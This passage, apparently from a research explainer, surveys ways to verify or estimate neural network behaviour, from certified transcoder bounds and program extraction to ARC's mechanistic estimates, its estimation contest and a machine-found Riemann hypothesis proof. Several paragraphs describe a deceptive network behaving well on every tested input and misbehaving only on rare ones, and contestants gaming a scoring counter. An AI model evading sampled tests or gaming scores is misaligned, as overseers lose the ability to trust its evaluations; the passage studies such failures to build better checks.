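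The optimiser shows only that an explanation can go wrong by at least some amount. To find an upper limit, Ladner and Althoff used a verifier to bound the difference between each explanation and the part of the model it describes, as Hadad and colleagues did for circuits. For a transcoder, the guarantee is

|MLP(h) − transcoder(h)| ≤ δ for every point h in the box

where the limit δ applies to each coordinate separately. For an autoencoder, the comparison is between h and the autoencoder's version of h. The true worst case lies between the largest difference the optimiser finds and the smallest δ the verifier can prove. Verification typically took 1.4 minutes per sentence and layer on a laptop.

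The worst-case difference grows with depth in all five models. The optimiser's figure and the verifier's limit both rise, so loose bounds alone don't explain the growth.

Ladner and Althoff then retrained the autoencoder for layer 6 of GPT-2. During training, they calculated the range of possible errors across each box and penalised its size. This lowered the certified limit by about 90%. It also reduced the average number of active features from 74 to 14, but made the autoencoder slightly less accurate on unaltered sentences.

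The limit is still high after retraining. The median δ was about 50, even though half of the boxes extended no more than 0.69 from their centre in any coordinate. A separate test with boxes of fixed size showed that the benefit of retraining also depends on box size.

| Distance from centre to edge | Median certified limit before retraining | After retraining |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 11 | 30 |
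| 0.05 | 68 | 40 |
| 0.1 | 320 | 95 |
| 0.5 | 51,200 | 18,102 |

For the smallest boxes, retraining made the guarantee almost three times weaker.

The verifier can also prove that a feature stays among the top 20 by calculating the range of activity each feature can have within the box. If fewer than 20 other features can reach a given feature's lowest possible activity, that feature must stay in the top 20. Even after retraining, only two or three of the original 20 features passed this test.

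A small δ wouldn't prove that an explanation describes the right mechanism either. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) studies transcoders that span several layers of a toy network whose real circuit is known. The transcoders can replace a multi-step calculation with a sum of one-step calculations, which matches the network's behaviour but obscures how it works. This is a problem for someone reading the explanation, though it may not affect a performance bound, for which any accurate stand-in will do.

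### Why verifying each layer is not enough

Ladner and Althoff built the box for each layer from the activity they recorded at that layer. They didn't prove that every point in one layer's box leads to a point in the next layer's box. If some points land outside that box, the next layer's guarantee doesn't cover them, and an error could pass through the model unnoticed.

They propose closing this gap by verifying one layer at a time and checking that all its possible outputs fit inside the next layer's box. At GPT-2's layer 6, the current boxes are about five times too small, and enlarging them would weaken the guarantees considerably. In the test with fixed-size boxes, increasing the distance to the edge fivefold, from 0.1 to 0.5, raised the retrained autoencoder's limit about 190-fold.

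Developers could instead give the verifier more time or retrain parts of the model so that its activity varies less. Tightening one layer would also make the following layers easier to verify. As with the certified circuits for image networks, even a complete chain would show only that the explanations stay close to the model near certain inputs, not that the model's answers are right.

### Extracting the algorithm as code

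In 2023, Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed going further and replacing the network with ordinary code. A neural network would learn a task, AI tools would extract the algorithm it had learned and rewrite it as code, and an automated prover would show that the code met a specification. Because people would use only the code, nobody would need to bound the difference between it and the network, the step that takes up most of a compact proof.

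Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, automated the extraction step for small networks. Tegmark was among the authors. Their system, MIPS, works on recurrent neural networks, which read an input one item at a time and update a list of internal numbers after each item. It has three steps:

1. Convert the internal numbers into whole numbers, so that the network becomes a table giving the next state for each current state and input.
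2. Search for a short formula that reproduces the table.
3. Write the formula as Python code.

For example, a network that tracks whether a list of bits contains an odd number of 1s needs only two states. The table has four entries, and the formula is to switch state whenever the next bit is 1.

MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4, which wrote programs without studying a network, solved 30, but MIPS solved 13 that GPT-4 did not. Language models have improved greatly since then and may now be able to write many of these programs directly. Extracting a program from a network is more useful when the network has learned a method that nobody knows how to describe.

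*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method for rewriting small transformers as RASP programs. The method often finds a simple program when the transformer still works on inputs longer than those it was trained on. These transformers are good candidates for the method because they are more likely to have learned a general rule.

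Progress on proofs about code has been much faster than on proofs about neural networks. Claude, for example, has written proofs about 123 software libraries. Gross suggested to Filan that people could simplify an AI system, learn how it works, and have another AI write a new version that follows the same principles but is easier to prove things about.

For Max-of-4, the new version would be a loop that stores the largest number so far. A short Lean proof would show that it is correct for lists of any length. The program would also be correct on the very small numbers that the networks fail to copy. But people already knew how to write this program. For tasks such as recognising a face in a photograph, nobody has a full specification to prove the code against. There may also be no short program to extract. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that capable language models might perform complex tasks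 in ways that have no simple description.

### Proving the outputs instead of the model

A third option is to leave the model as it is and prove things about its outputs. If a language model writes a program to control a machine, a prover can check the program before anyone runs it. Nobody needs to understand the model, because a bad program will fail the check. This works only for outputs with a precise specification, which include a lot of software but not most advice or conversation.

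Gross told Filan that when the goal is a guarantee, it makes much more sense to prove things about an AI's outputs than about the AI itself. In the most critical settings, Gross would avoid relying on a general language model at all. A model could instead write a smaller program for the job, which would take less compute to run and be easier to verify.

Filan objected that people still do many important jobs because nobody has managed to write programs that do them as well. Aircraft still have pilots, partly because taking off and landing are hard, and airports have human controllers. If people outperform any program that can be verified, a large, opaque AI system might too. Using the verified program would then mean accepting worse average results in exchange for a guarantee.

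Gross accepted that some critical tasks might need such a system. Proving anything about it would take AI that understood both the task and how the system came to behave well. Filan wasn't sure which approach would win out as AI gets better at both doing tasks and proving things. In the nearer term, Gross expected more progress from automating code and its proofs than from proving things about complicated AI systems.

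## Replacing proofs with estimates

A proof has to allow for the worst that the unexplained part of a network could do. ARC, which supported the first compact proofs, is now working towards mechanistic estimates, which avoid this problem but come with no guarantee. It wants to calculate a network's performance from the weights, treating whatever nobody has explained as random unless there is evidence that it isn't. Like a compact proof, a mechanistic estimate uses knowledge of how the network works to avoid running every input.

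### Treating the Max-of-4 noise as random

The structureless noise in the attention table of Max-of-4 is the product of four leftover matrices. Their overall sizes multiply to about 1,930, which gives a worst-case limit of 2,732 on the difference between two entries in the same row.

An average-case calculation can start from the same sizes. Suppose the entries of each matrix are independent random numbers that average zero. Each entry in the product of two such matrices is then a sum of 32 terms with random signs, most of which cancel. On average, this makes the squared size of the product 32 times smaller than the two squared sizes multiplied together. Four matrices take three multiplications, so the overall size of the noise table should be about

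1,930 / √(32 × 32 × 32) ≈ 10.7

The table has 64 × 64 entries, so a typical entry is 10.7 / 64, or 0.17, and two entries in the same row typically differ by about 0.24. The largest difference is bigger because it is the maximum over 129,024 pairs. In Gross and colleagues' test with random matrices, the largest difference averaged 1.31, so the average-case assumption gives a value much closer to the true 1.85 than the worst-case limit does.

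All this depends on the noise being random. Someone could choose four matrices of the same sizes so that each one stretches the direction the previous one produces. The largest difference could then reach 2,732, while an estimate based only on sizes would still be 0.24 for a typical pair. Nobody chose the Max-of-4 weights to deceive anyone, but an estimator for a network that might contain hidden bad behaviour needs a way to detect such an arrangement.

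### The no-coincidence principle

ARC's programme relies on the no-coincidence principle, a conjecture that if a system does something extremely unlikely under a simple random model, there must be a structural reason. One of ARC's examples is a random circuit of reversible logic gates that returns every input unchanged. If a circuit on N bits acts like a random shuffle of its 2ᴺ possible inputs, the chance of this is 1 in (2ᴺ)!, which is 1 in 40,320 for three bits and about 1 in 10³⁵ for five. Finding such a circuit would be a reason to look for an explanation, such as the second half undoing the first.

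ARC wants to give such explanations to the estimator as advice. For the aligned matrices, the advice would be the directions they share. The advice has to be compact, since otherwise it could be a list of the network's answers. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind system that learned board games by playing against itself, shows how compact it might be. The rules of the games, the training algorithm and a random seed determine all its weights, so together they are a very short description of the network. But using that description means repeating the training, so ARC imagines adding longer descriptions that take less time to run.

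Replacing proofs with estimates is the least developed part of the programme. A researcher at ARC says the organisation doesn't yet have a non-trivial example that it fully understands, and that continued failure to find one would be "a huge red flag".

### What makes an estimate mechanistic

ARC has no precise definition of "mechanistic". Its working rule is that an estimator must never assume that unexamined behaviour resembles examined behaviour. The rule applies to the parts of a network as well as the whole, so if two neurons are active together on 100 sampled inputs, the estimator can't assume that they usually are.

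ARC illustrates the rule by estimating an average score for the whole numbers below 2³⁰. Each number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. Suppose we check 100 numbers and find 60 scores of +1 and 40 of −1. Sampling gives an estimate of 0.2. A mechanistic estimate might start by presuming that the two scores are equally common and that the numbers' scores are independent. The unchecked numbers then contribute zero, and the estimate is 20 / 2³⁰, or about 0.00000002.

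Mathematicians have proved that the two scores are equally common in the long run, but not that they are independent. If the presumption of independence is wrong, the no-coincidence principle implies that there is a reason, which someone could supply as advice.

The rule matters for safety because a deceptive network could behave well on every input anyone tests. That good behavior would count as evidence about the remaining inputs in a sampling-based estimate, but not in a mechanistic one.

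### Two ways to judge an estimate

ARC compares an estimate's mean squared error with that of random sampling using the same amount of computation. In its matching sampling principle, ARC conjectures that for any network architecture and any level of precision, some mechanistic estimator does at least as well as sampling on average over random networks. For trained networks, the estimator would also need suitable advice.

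Surprise accounting is a harder test. It measures surprise in bits, where an event with a probability of 1 in 2ᵏ has k bits of surprise. For example, if we expected a network to guess, its answering 100 yes-or-no questions correctly has 100 bits of surprise. An explanation should reduce that number, but every check it relies on adds surprise of its own. A check whose two outcomes were equally likely adds one bit. The total is the surprise in the explanation plus the surprise that remains given the explanation.

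ARC compares this total with the number of bits of optimisation that training used to select the weights. If the total is no larger, ARC says that we fully understand the network.

### A network with ten weights

ARC's *AlgZoo*, released in January 2026, is a collection of trained networks with between 8 and 1,408 weights. The simplest one that the post works through has ten weights. It takes two numbers and must output the position of the second-largest, which is the smaller of the two.

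The network keeps two internal numbers, p and q, which start at zero. ARC built an ideal version by hand. When it reads a number x, it makes the following updates, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero:

- new p = ReLU(q − p + x)
- new q = ReLU(p − q − x)

At the end, the first position scores p − q and the second scores q − p. Suppose the inputs are 3 and then 5. After the 3, p is 3 and q is 0. After the 5, p is 2 and q is 0, so the first position scores 2 and the second scores −2. The first position correctly gets the higher score because 3 is the smaller number. In general, p − q ends up as the second input minus the first, so the ideal network is never wrong.

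The trained network comes close to this. Write x₀ and x₁ for the inputs. The second position's score minus the first's is always

a₀x₀ − a₁x₁

with positive coefficients that depend on which of six wedges of the plane contains the point (x₀, x₁). In four wedges, the difference always has the right sign. The other two contain the line x₀ = x₁, where the right answer changes. There, the two coefficients are equal to within about one part in 2,048, so the network changes its answer very slightly off that line.

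The angle between the two lines is about 1/4,096 of a radian. The gap occurs on both sides of the origin, so it covers 1/2,048 of a radian out of a full circle of 2π. The inputs are standard normal (bell-curve) random numbers, so every direction is equally likely. The error rate should be about 1 in 2π × 2,048, or 1 in 13,000, which is very close to what ARC measured. Getting this close by sampling would take tens of thousands of runs.

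The surprise in this explanation comes to about 40 bits:

- **14 bits** for the signs of the ten weights and for whether each of the four update weights is larger or smaller than 1 in size.
- **4 bits** for which coefficient is larger in each of the four easy wedges.
- **22 bits** for the near-equality of the coefficients in the other two wedges, at 11 bits each.

ARC thinks training plausibly needed about as many bits of optimisation, because it had to make those coefficients nearly equal. In this case the estimate is also almost a proof, since calculating the coefficients exactly would give the exact error rate.

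### Larger AlgZoo networks

The number of wedges grows exponentially with the number of steps, so checking each one soon becomes impractical. ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the work for a network with 32 weights that finds the second-largest of three numbers with 98.5% accuracy. The resulting estimate roughly matches the one from sampling. ARC believes it "more-or-less" understands this network, the largest for which it makes that claim.

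The next network ARC studied closely has 432 weights and finds the second-largest of ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy. Some of its 16 neurons have a clear function. One stores the largest number before the latest input, and another stores how much the latest input raised that maximum. Others calculate the maximum with one input left out. ARC used this idea to build by hand a network that is 99% accurate. But most of the other 11 neurons in the trained network have dense connections that nobody has explained, and the approximations leave errors that ARC hasn't dealt with. ARC still has no good estimate of the trained network's accuracy, and would consider an estimate that matched sampling a major breakthrough.

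One reader has since claimed, in a summary written by an AI model, to have solved this network exactly. The code is private. The claimed accuracy matches a sampled figure to all six decimal places. An independent calculation would normally differ slightly from a sampled figure, so the method may just be sorting the mistakes found in the sample into categories. In the same discussion, ARC's executive director, Paul Christiano, said that explaining the AlgZoo networks would still be a huge milestone.

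### Wide random networks

ARC has made more progress on networks with no learned structure. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte et al., May 2026) studies networks with random weights and standard normal inputs. It presents a program that estimates such a network's average output from its weights, without running any inputs through the network.

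One way to estimate a network's average output is to work out how the activity at each layer is distributed. Suppose the inputs are independent and normal, each with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and a neuron in the first layer multiplies two of them by 3 and 4 and adds the results. The sum is normal with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of √(3² + 4²) = 5. If the neuron then replaces negative sums with zero, its average output is exactly 5/√(2π), or about 2.0.

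Later layers are harder because their inputs are no longer normal and the neurons are correlated. The program describes these distributions by their cumulants. First-order cumulants are averages, second-order cumulants measure how neurons vary together, and higher-order cumulants measure departures from a normal distribution. At each layer, the program updates the cumulants up to a chosen order, K. A higher K usually gives a better estimate but takes more computation.

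Wu and colleagues proved that, for a fixed number of layers and high enough precision, the best version of the method reduces the computation needed, compared with sampling, by a factor equal to the network's width, ignoring constants. The proof covers polynomial neurons, but the experiments used ReLU. With a width of 256, the method beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 on networks with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 on networks with four. On networks with eight hidden layers, it was worse than sampling when K was 4.

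Depth is a problem because errors build up from layer to layer. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error is at most proportional to (L/n)ᴷ, where L is the number of hidden layers and n is the width. For a width of 256 and K = 3, (L/n)ᴷ is about 1/262,000 with four layers and 1/512 with 32 layers.

The method is especially good at estimating the probability of rare events, which sampling tends to miss. Wu and colleagues asked how often a neuron's input exceeds a high threshold. The program used about as much computation as drawing 5,695 samples, which would usually miss any event rarer than 1 in 5,695. It estimated probabilities 100 times lower than that with a relative error under 30%.

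Estimates also allow training without examples, since a small change in the weights gives a predictable change in the estimate. Wu and colleagues used this method to train a small network to imitate one with random weights. It worked, but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training, perhaps because the error guarantees hold only for random weights. The same approach could eventually train a model to avoid a disaster that never appears in its training examples, but that would require good estimates for trained networks, which nobody has.

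### Estimation error as a target for AI search

An AI system could search for better estimators by changing the program, measuring its error and keeping the changes that reduce it. ARC set up a public contest for this kind of search, partly to find out what language models can do. It encouraged contestants to use the models and did not require anyone to understand the resulting code.

Each entry is a program that receives the weights of random networks and estimates their average outputs. AIcrowd, the platform that runs the contest, multiplies the squared error by the share of the computing budget used, but the multiplier can't fall below a set minimum. The budget is enough to run each network about 65,000 times.

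The organisers compare each estimate with a reference value from a far larger sample, instead of using a proof checker. One estimate could be close by luck, so they average over many networks. For the final ranking, they generate new networks from private random seeds, as described in AIcrowd's *Phase 1 final evaluation question*, so entries tuned to the public networks should do worse. For a single trained network, ARC suggests adding noise to the weights to make many variants with different accuracies and testing the estimator on all of them.

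These tests show how reliable an estimator has been on similar networks, whereas a proof checker settles a claim about one network. The tests also need a reference value to compare the estimate with. When a failure is too rare for sampling to find, nobody can check the estimate directly, so trust in it depends on how well the method did on more common events.

The score is also easier to game than proof length. ARC warned at the start that entrants could hack the program that counts operations. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* bans compiled code and any other computation that the program can't track. The two leading entries in Phase 1 had errors far below anything a published method could explain. *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026), a contestant's survey of the entries, reports that both disappeared from the leaderboard without a technical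 explanation.

Even an honest entry can score well without relying on any understanding of the network. Scoring by proof length gives almost no credit for checking inputs one by one, but the contest permits sampling, and AIcrowd reports that the best methods in Phase 1 tended to be variations of it. An earlier edition of the survey, *A technique census of Phase 1*, reports that the gain from third-order cumulants fell from 46-fold at four layers to 1.3-fold at 32, the depth used in Phase 1. A simpler version that tracked only the first two orders had about 40 times the squared error of plain sampling. Strong entries instead ran the network on about 66,000 inputs in carefully spaced directions. One team cut the cumulant method's error by 77%, but jamesrahenry notes that the method was still eight times worse than evenly spaced inputs.

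The organisers made the networks wider and shallower for Phase 2, which closed to entries in October 2026. Both phases also offered a prize for ideas, which ARC judges at its discretion. ARC's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* (2026) state a preference for mechanistic methods and welcome code written by a language model if someone can understand it. *A technique census of Phase 1* records that one entrant said AI tools had done most of the work.

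### Proving part and sampling the rest

People can also combine a proof with sampling. In an imaginary case from the cubic proof for Max-of-4, the proof certified 10,800 of 11,532 inputs and counted the other 732 as failures. Suppose we run the network on a random 100 of those 732 and it gets 95 right. We would then estimate its accuracy over the whole case as

(10,800 + 0.95 × 732) / 11,532 ≈ 0.997

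Only 6% of the inputs are uncertain, so drawing 100 samples from them gives a standard error of about 0.14 percentage points. Drawing the 100 samples from the whole case would give about 0.55 points. The certified part still has a guarantee, but the rest of the estimate holds only with high probability.

Several contest entries combined mathematical estimates with sampling, without a proof. One analysed the first nine layers mathematically, used the result to estimate the error in its sampled activity at that point, and corrected the final answer accordingly. According to jamesrahenry, this cut the error by 17.6% on average and helped on 34 of 50 networks. *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026) describes a Phase 2 entry that weights a mathematical estimate at 75% and sampling at 25%, with an error about 25% below its baseline. A mixture can be more accurate than either method alone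 because their errors partly cancel.

These hybrids are not fully mechanistic by ARC's rule, because they assume that untested inputs resemble the sampled ones. That assumption is reasonable for Max-of-4, but a network that behaves badly only on very rare inputs could pass every sampled test. A hybrid would help against such a network only if the proof covered those inputs.

ARC accepts sampling as a way to learn what the inputs are like, because nobody can deduce from a model's weights how often people ask for help with homework. ARC argues that training may have shaped the model to look good to its testers, but nothing has shaped the outside world to do so.

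### From random networks to trained ones

ARC ultimately plans to watch a model throughout training, record each new structure as it forms, and give these records to the estimator as advice. The estimator would then estimate how often the model will cause a catastrophe, and developers would train the model to reduce that estimate.

Studying only the finished weights might not be enough. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient analysis reveals anything beyond its inputs and outputs. ARC thinks standard mechanistic analysis would be hopeless on a network whose weights were scrambled this way. Watching the structure form during training might avoid the problem.

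Christiano returned to lead ARC in 2026 and planned to spend the next six months mainly on this research. He thinks it very likely that good explanations of neural networks exist. ARC's plan also requires that finding them be little harder than training the networks, and he gives that less than even odds. He sees about a 10% chance that ARC will achieve its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers obsolete. If the approach is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.

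ARC's researchers already use AI extensively, and ARC has been hiring someone to automate as much of their work as possible. People don't have to be able to read the explanations, as long as an algorithm can use them. But Christiano insists that the methods scale, and is prepared to abandon any whose compute requirements grow faster than those of training.

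## Whether people can learn from a machine-found proof

Filan worried that even if an automatic search found a short, valid proof that a language model behaves well, people might read it and feel they had learned nothing. Something similar happened in mathematics in November 2026, when computers confirmed an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis before anyone could explain it.

### Three views of what an explanation is for

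Gross told Filan that a compact enough proof would at least show that an explanation exists. Until someone finds such a proof, a network's behaviour might have no explanation shorter than running the network. After that, Gross said, what remains is "a translation problem" between the language of mathematics and the language of the human brain. Gross doesn't expect the raw proof to enlighten anyone. For people to learn from it, the proof might have to be extremely short, and someone might have to separate the account of the algorithm from the rest. But once the explanation is short enough for a person to hold in mind, Gross sees no deeper obstacle to teaching it.

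ARC's plan doesn't need people to read the explanations. An explanation is advice for an algorithm that estimates how often a model will cause a catastrophe, and it succeeds if the estimate improves. *Can AI truly prove anything?* (Nesterov, 2026) points out that people already treat software in much this way. Anyone can train a network that beats a chess grandmaster, although nobody can look at its matrices and say what chess insight it uses.

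The philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede think that a mathematical proof people can't learn from lacks something essential. *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) distinguishes two notions of proof. A logical proof can be checked by a machine that doesn't understand it. An intelligible proof contains ideas that people can grasp, pass on and use to make further progress. Logical proofs used to be intelligible too, because no mathematician could write an enormously complicated one without first grasping the ideas behind it. AI can now produce logical proofs that aren't intelligible. De Toffoli and Duede call such a proof an "answer" and reserve "solution" for a proof that is both logical and intelligible.

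De Toffoli and Duede add another reason in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*: a proof lets people believe a statement without relying on someone else's word, because in principle they can check it themselves. Someone who can't follow a proof has to trust the software that checked it.

De Toffoli and Duede don't dismiss formal proof. They also warn about the opposite problem, in which a grand idea with an incomplete proof holds up a field because nobody knows whether the result is true.

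How much the missing ideas matter depends on what people wanted from the proof. In early September, Tao (2026) warned that an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem could spoil it as a source of further advances. Engineers already know how to simulate fluids well, so the problem was valuable mainly for the ideas it would produce. A guarantee about a deployed AI model would be useful even if nobody could follow the proof, as long as people understood the theorem.

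Gross wants to learn ideas from a proof as well as get a guarantee from it. Networks do things that nobody knows how to program, and Gross would like interpretability to reveal how mathematics and programming are done, or what deception consists of. An unreadable proof would not help with that.

### Where the algorithm is in a proof

According to Gross, compact proofs explain both how anything could compute the right answer in this way and how this particular set of weights comes to do so.

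For the networks that combine permutations, the idealised network is the answer to the first question. Bounding the gap between it and the real network answers the second question and takes up nearly all of the proof. Gross compared this step to the statistical testing in a scientific paper, which is fiddly but much the same whatever the hypothesis.

A reader would learn mainly from the idealised network and from how the proof sorts inputs into cases. For Max-of-4, this part is tiny: attend to the largest number and copy it. A search could be made to output it separately by requiring every proof to have three parts:

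1. **The ideal:** a short program that describes the idealised calculation.
2. **The margin:** a proof that the ideal gives the right answer, with a lower limit m(x) on how far that answer's score exceeds every other score on input x.
3. **The gap:** an upper limit g(x) on how much the real network could reduce that lead.

The network is guaranteed to be right whenever g(x) is smaller than m(x), so the proved accuracy is the share of inputs for which this holds. The search should keep the first two parts short because people would read them, and keep the computation in the third low because only a machine would need to go through it. Much of the third part could come from a shared library of bounding techniques.

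The ideal would have to be kept from reading the network's weights, because otherwise the search could submit "run the network", which is short and perfectly accurate. For Max-of-4, the search could also submit "return the largest number", which leaves out both attention and copying. Requiring the third part to compare the ideal with the network step by step would prevent this, since the ideal would then need steps of its own.

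Gross would also like a search to return proofs at several levels of detail. He mentioned Matryoshka sparse autoencoders, which learn descriptions of different sparsity in a single training run, so that people can choose between them afterwards. The Max-of-4 proofs already form such a series. Brute force assumes nothing about the network, the cubic proof needs one idea, and the sub-cubic proofs need several. Gross was surprised by how little detail the cubic proof needed. A reader could start with the longest proof and learn something new about the network from each shorter one.

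### Short to check and short to read

Proof length is the number of operations a machine carries out, so it can be a poor guide to how hard a proof is for a person to read. The brute-force proof for Max-of-4 is the longest, but it is a loop that is easy to understand. The cubic proof takes far fewer operations, but understanding why it is valid requires the argument about pure sequences.

An extremely short proof would be quick to read, since a proof with 1,000 steps can't contain much more than 1,000 things to look at. But a proof about a network has to include every weight at least once, unless some weights can be shown in advance not to matter. Reading a billion weights at one per second would take about 32 years, so nobody will read such a proof about a large language model in full, however good the search becomes.

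Gross's view therefore relies on the ideal being short, which a compact proof doesn't guarantee. A proof with a few billion steps would be tiny compared with brute force on a large dataset, but it could contain an ideal with hundreds of millions of settings. Such a proof would show that the network's computation can be compressed, but not that it can be compressed enough for a person to understand.

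### The integral in modular addition

The Max-of-4 proofs don't seem to have taught the researchers anything new about how the network finds the largest number. They had already interpreted the network, and they used the proofs to measure how good that interpretation was. Gross thinks they found the main structure and that what remains may be subtle coincidences that keep the noise small.

In *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024), by contrast, Chun Hei Yip, Rajashree Agrawal, Lawrence Chan and Gross tried to shorten a proof about a network that does modular addition, and discovered that the network approximates an integral. Earlier research had shown that these networks place numbers around a circle, but had not explained their layer of neurons.

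A 12-hour clock shows how the circle works. Each number n has the angle 30° × n, so adding numbers means adding angles. The angles of 9 and 5 are 270° and 150°. They add up to 420°, which is the same position as 60°, the angle of 2. So 9 + 5 = 2 on the clock.

The network has to add the angles using neurons that replace negative numbers with zero. In a simplified version, each neuron has its own angle φ and receives

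cos(θₐ + φ) + cos(θ_b + φ) = 2 · cos((θₐ − θ_b)/2) · cos((θₐ + θ_b)/2 + φ)

where a and b are the numbers to add. After replacing negative values with zero, the neuron changes the score of each possible answer c in proportion to cos(θ_c + 2φ). The weights on the two sides of the neurons looked random, but Yip and colleagues found that they were closely related. In terms of angles, the relation is a factor of two, which is why 2φ appears on the output side.

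Now suppose there are many neurons, with their angles spread evenly around the circle. Adding up their effects is like adding up thin rectangles under a curve, so the total is close to an integral. Leaving out the first cosine, whose size affects all answers equally and whose sign turns out not to matter, the integral is

∫ ReLU(cos((θₐ + θ_b)/2 + φ)) · cos(θ_c + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ · cos(θₐ + θ_b − θ_c)

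with φ going once around the circle. The result is largest when θ_c matches θₐ + θ_b, which makes c the right answer. For 9 + 5, the answer 2 gets a score of 0.67, while 1 and 3 each get 0.58.

The left-out factor is close to zero when the two numbers are nearly opposite each other on the circle. The networks compensate by using several circles, each with the numbers in a different order.

To see why the integral comes out this way, write ψ for (θₐ + θ_b)/2 + φ. This turns the integral into

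∫ ReLU(cos ψ) · cos(2ψ + θ_c − θₐ − θ_b) dψ

The total around a full circle doesn't depend on the starting point, so the inputs no longer affect the ReLU. They come out of the integral as cos(θₐ + θ_b − θ_c), multiplied by a constant. For ReLU, the constant is ⅔, but the proof only needs it to be positive. Gross told Filan that the argument hardly depends on which non-linear function the neurons use.

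The proof can therefore handle all the neurons together instead of running them on every pair of numbers. It still has to bound the difference between the integral and the total area of a finite number of rectangles, and those bounds aren't very tight.

### Whether the insight came from the proof

Attempts to shorten the proof showed the researchers where their understanding was incomplete, but the integral came from people examining the weights.

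Gross credits Yip with discovering the symmetry while studying the network's neurons, and says the discovery inspired the later study of permutations. The proof that the integral gives the right answer contains the same symmetry argument, but only a very careful reading reveals it. Once that argument is extracted, all that remains is to show that a single number is positive. A finished proof can therefore contain a useful idea that isn't obvious at first, though by Gross's account this one was discovered by studying the network.

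People can also learn from failed proofs. For example, bounds of zero led Wu and colleagues to discover that about half of the permutation networks worked differently.

If a machine searched for the proof, people would see only the final version unless the search kept a record of its failures. That record could show which part of each bound was loosest and which new claim about the network tightened it. For modular addition, it would show the bound improving when the search first used the factor of two. People might learn more from a few such entries than from the final proof. But this is a guess from one case, and nobody has compared what people learn from reading a finished proof with what they learn from taking part in the search.

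### The Riemann hypothesis proof

The Riemann hypothesis is a claim about where the zeta function, which is closely tied to the prime numbers, equals zero. It limits how far the number of primes can differ from a simple prediction. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with Claude. He released it as 175,187 Lean files, with about 17.5 million lines in total, without an accompanying paper. Jay (2026) reports in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* that only one file contained comments.

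The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified both the statement and the proof the next day. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that one independent checking program accepted the whole proof in less than 28 minutes. A person reading one line per second without a break would need about 203 days to read it.

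Alpöge announced that the written argument was more than 250,000 pages long. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Alpöge later called this figure a joke and that the real length is about 60,000 pages. Alpöge also guessed that most of the proof would turn out to be unnecessary.

Within two days, mathematicians could describe the overall plan. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the proof into 14 components and summarises it in three steps:

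1. The arithmetic part shows that certain sums over primes never exceed x^(1/2 + 9ε), where ε can be as small as one likes. This holds for every x between Y and Y^(3/2), for arbitrarily large values of Y.
2. A zero in the wrong place would push the sums above that limit, so there are none on one side of the critical line, where the hypothesis places the zeros.
3. A known symmetry of the zeta function rules out zeros on the other side as well.

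The second and third steps use well-understood methods. The difficult step is the first, which uses a chain of about √x theta lifts, each of which turns one highly symmetric function into another. When x is a million, the chain has about a thousand lifts.

A reader who knows the plan of the proof is still far from understanding it. *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) ranks three AI-assisted results from the same day by how well people had digested them, and puts this proof last. In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, written three days after the release, the number theorist who blogs as Persiflage (2026) welcomed the proof but stressed that the goal is understanding, which mathematicians would still have to reach together. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that the computer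 scientist Scott Aaronson expects distilling the ideas to take years.

The most detailed prose account was *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026), which the mathematician Michael Rubinstein wrote with the help of Claude, Codex and Gemini. He posted a 164-page version on 21 November and a 265-page version a day later. The guide derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality, an upper bound on a sum over prime powers. It then reduces that inequality to 13 hypotheses stated in classical terms, none of which it proves outright.

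On 2 December, *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gave a shorter derivation that also leaves a key arithmetic bound unproved. So after 12 days, people could explain how the conclusion follows from the bound, but their accounts still relied on the Lean proof for the bound itself. Jack Thorne has since given a talk on the proof to a full lecture theatre in Cambridge, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*.

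### Shortening the proof

Mathematicians and programmers also tried to shorten the Lean proof. Jay reports that the final argument takes up only 6.6% of it. The rest builds the tools the argument needs, many of which Mathlib lacked. A program that deleted everything the final theorem didn't use removed only about 8% of the code, and the trimmed version never compiled.

By 26 November, the Lean community had shortened the proof by about a fifth. On 25 November, Luke Sernau, an Anthropic researcher, had released a complete rewrite that he produced with colleagues and Claude. Rubinstein's checks show that the rewrite proves exactly the same five theorems.

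| Version | Date | Lines of Lean |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 20 November | 17.5 million |
| Trimmed by the community | 26 November | 13.7 million |
| Rewritten, readable edition | 25 November | 300,000 (478,000 with comments and blank lines) |
| Rewritten, compact edition | 25 November | 76,000 (113,000 with comments and blank lines) |

The compact edition has about 1/230 as many lines as the original. Jay reports that the original took 21 hours to build on a powerful cloud machine, while the compact edition takes one to two hours on a 12-core computer with Mathlib already installed.

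Progress then slowed. Dehaye (2026), in *News from the front lines of AI disruption*, reports that by 27 November contributors had merged more than 2,000 further changes into the readable edition, which still had about 480,000 lines. The number of definitions and lemmas that the final theorem depends on had fallen by only 1.5%. Dehaye, a mathematician who once worked on the zeta function, thinks the effort is stuck and that a much shorter proof would require a bigger mathematical step.

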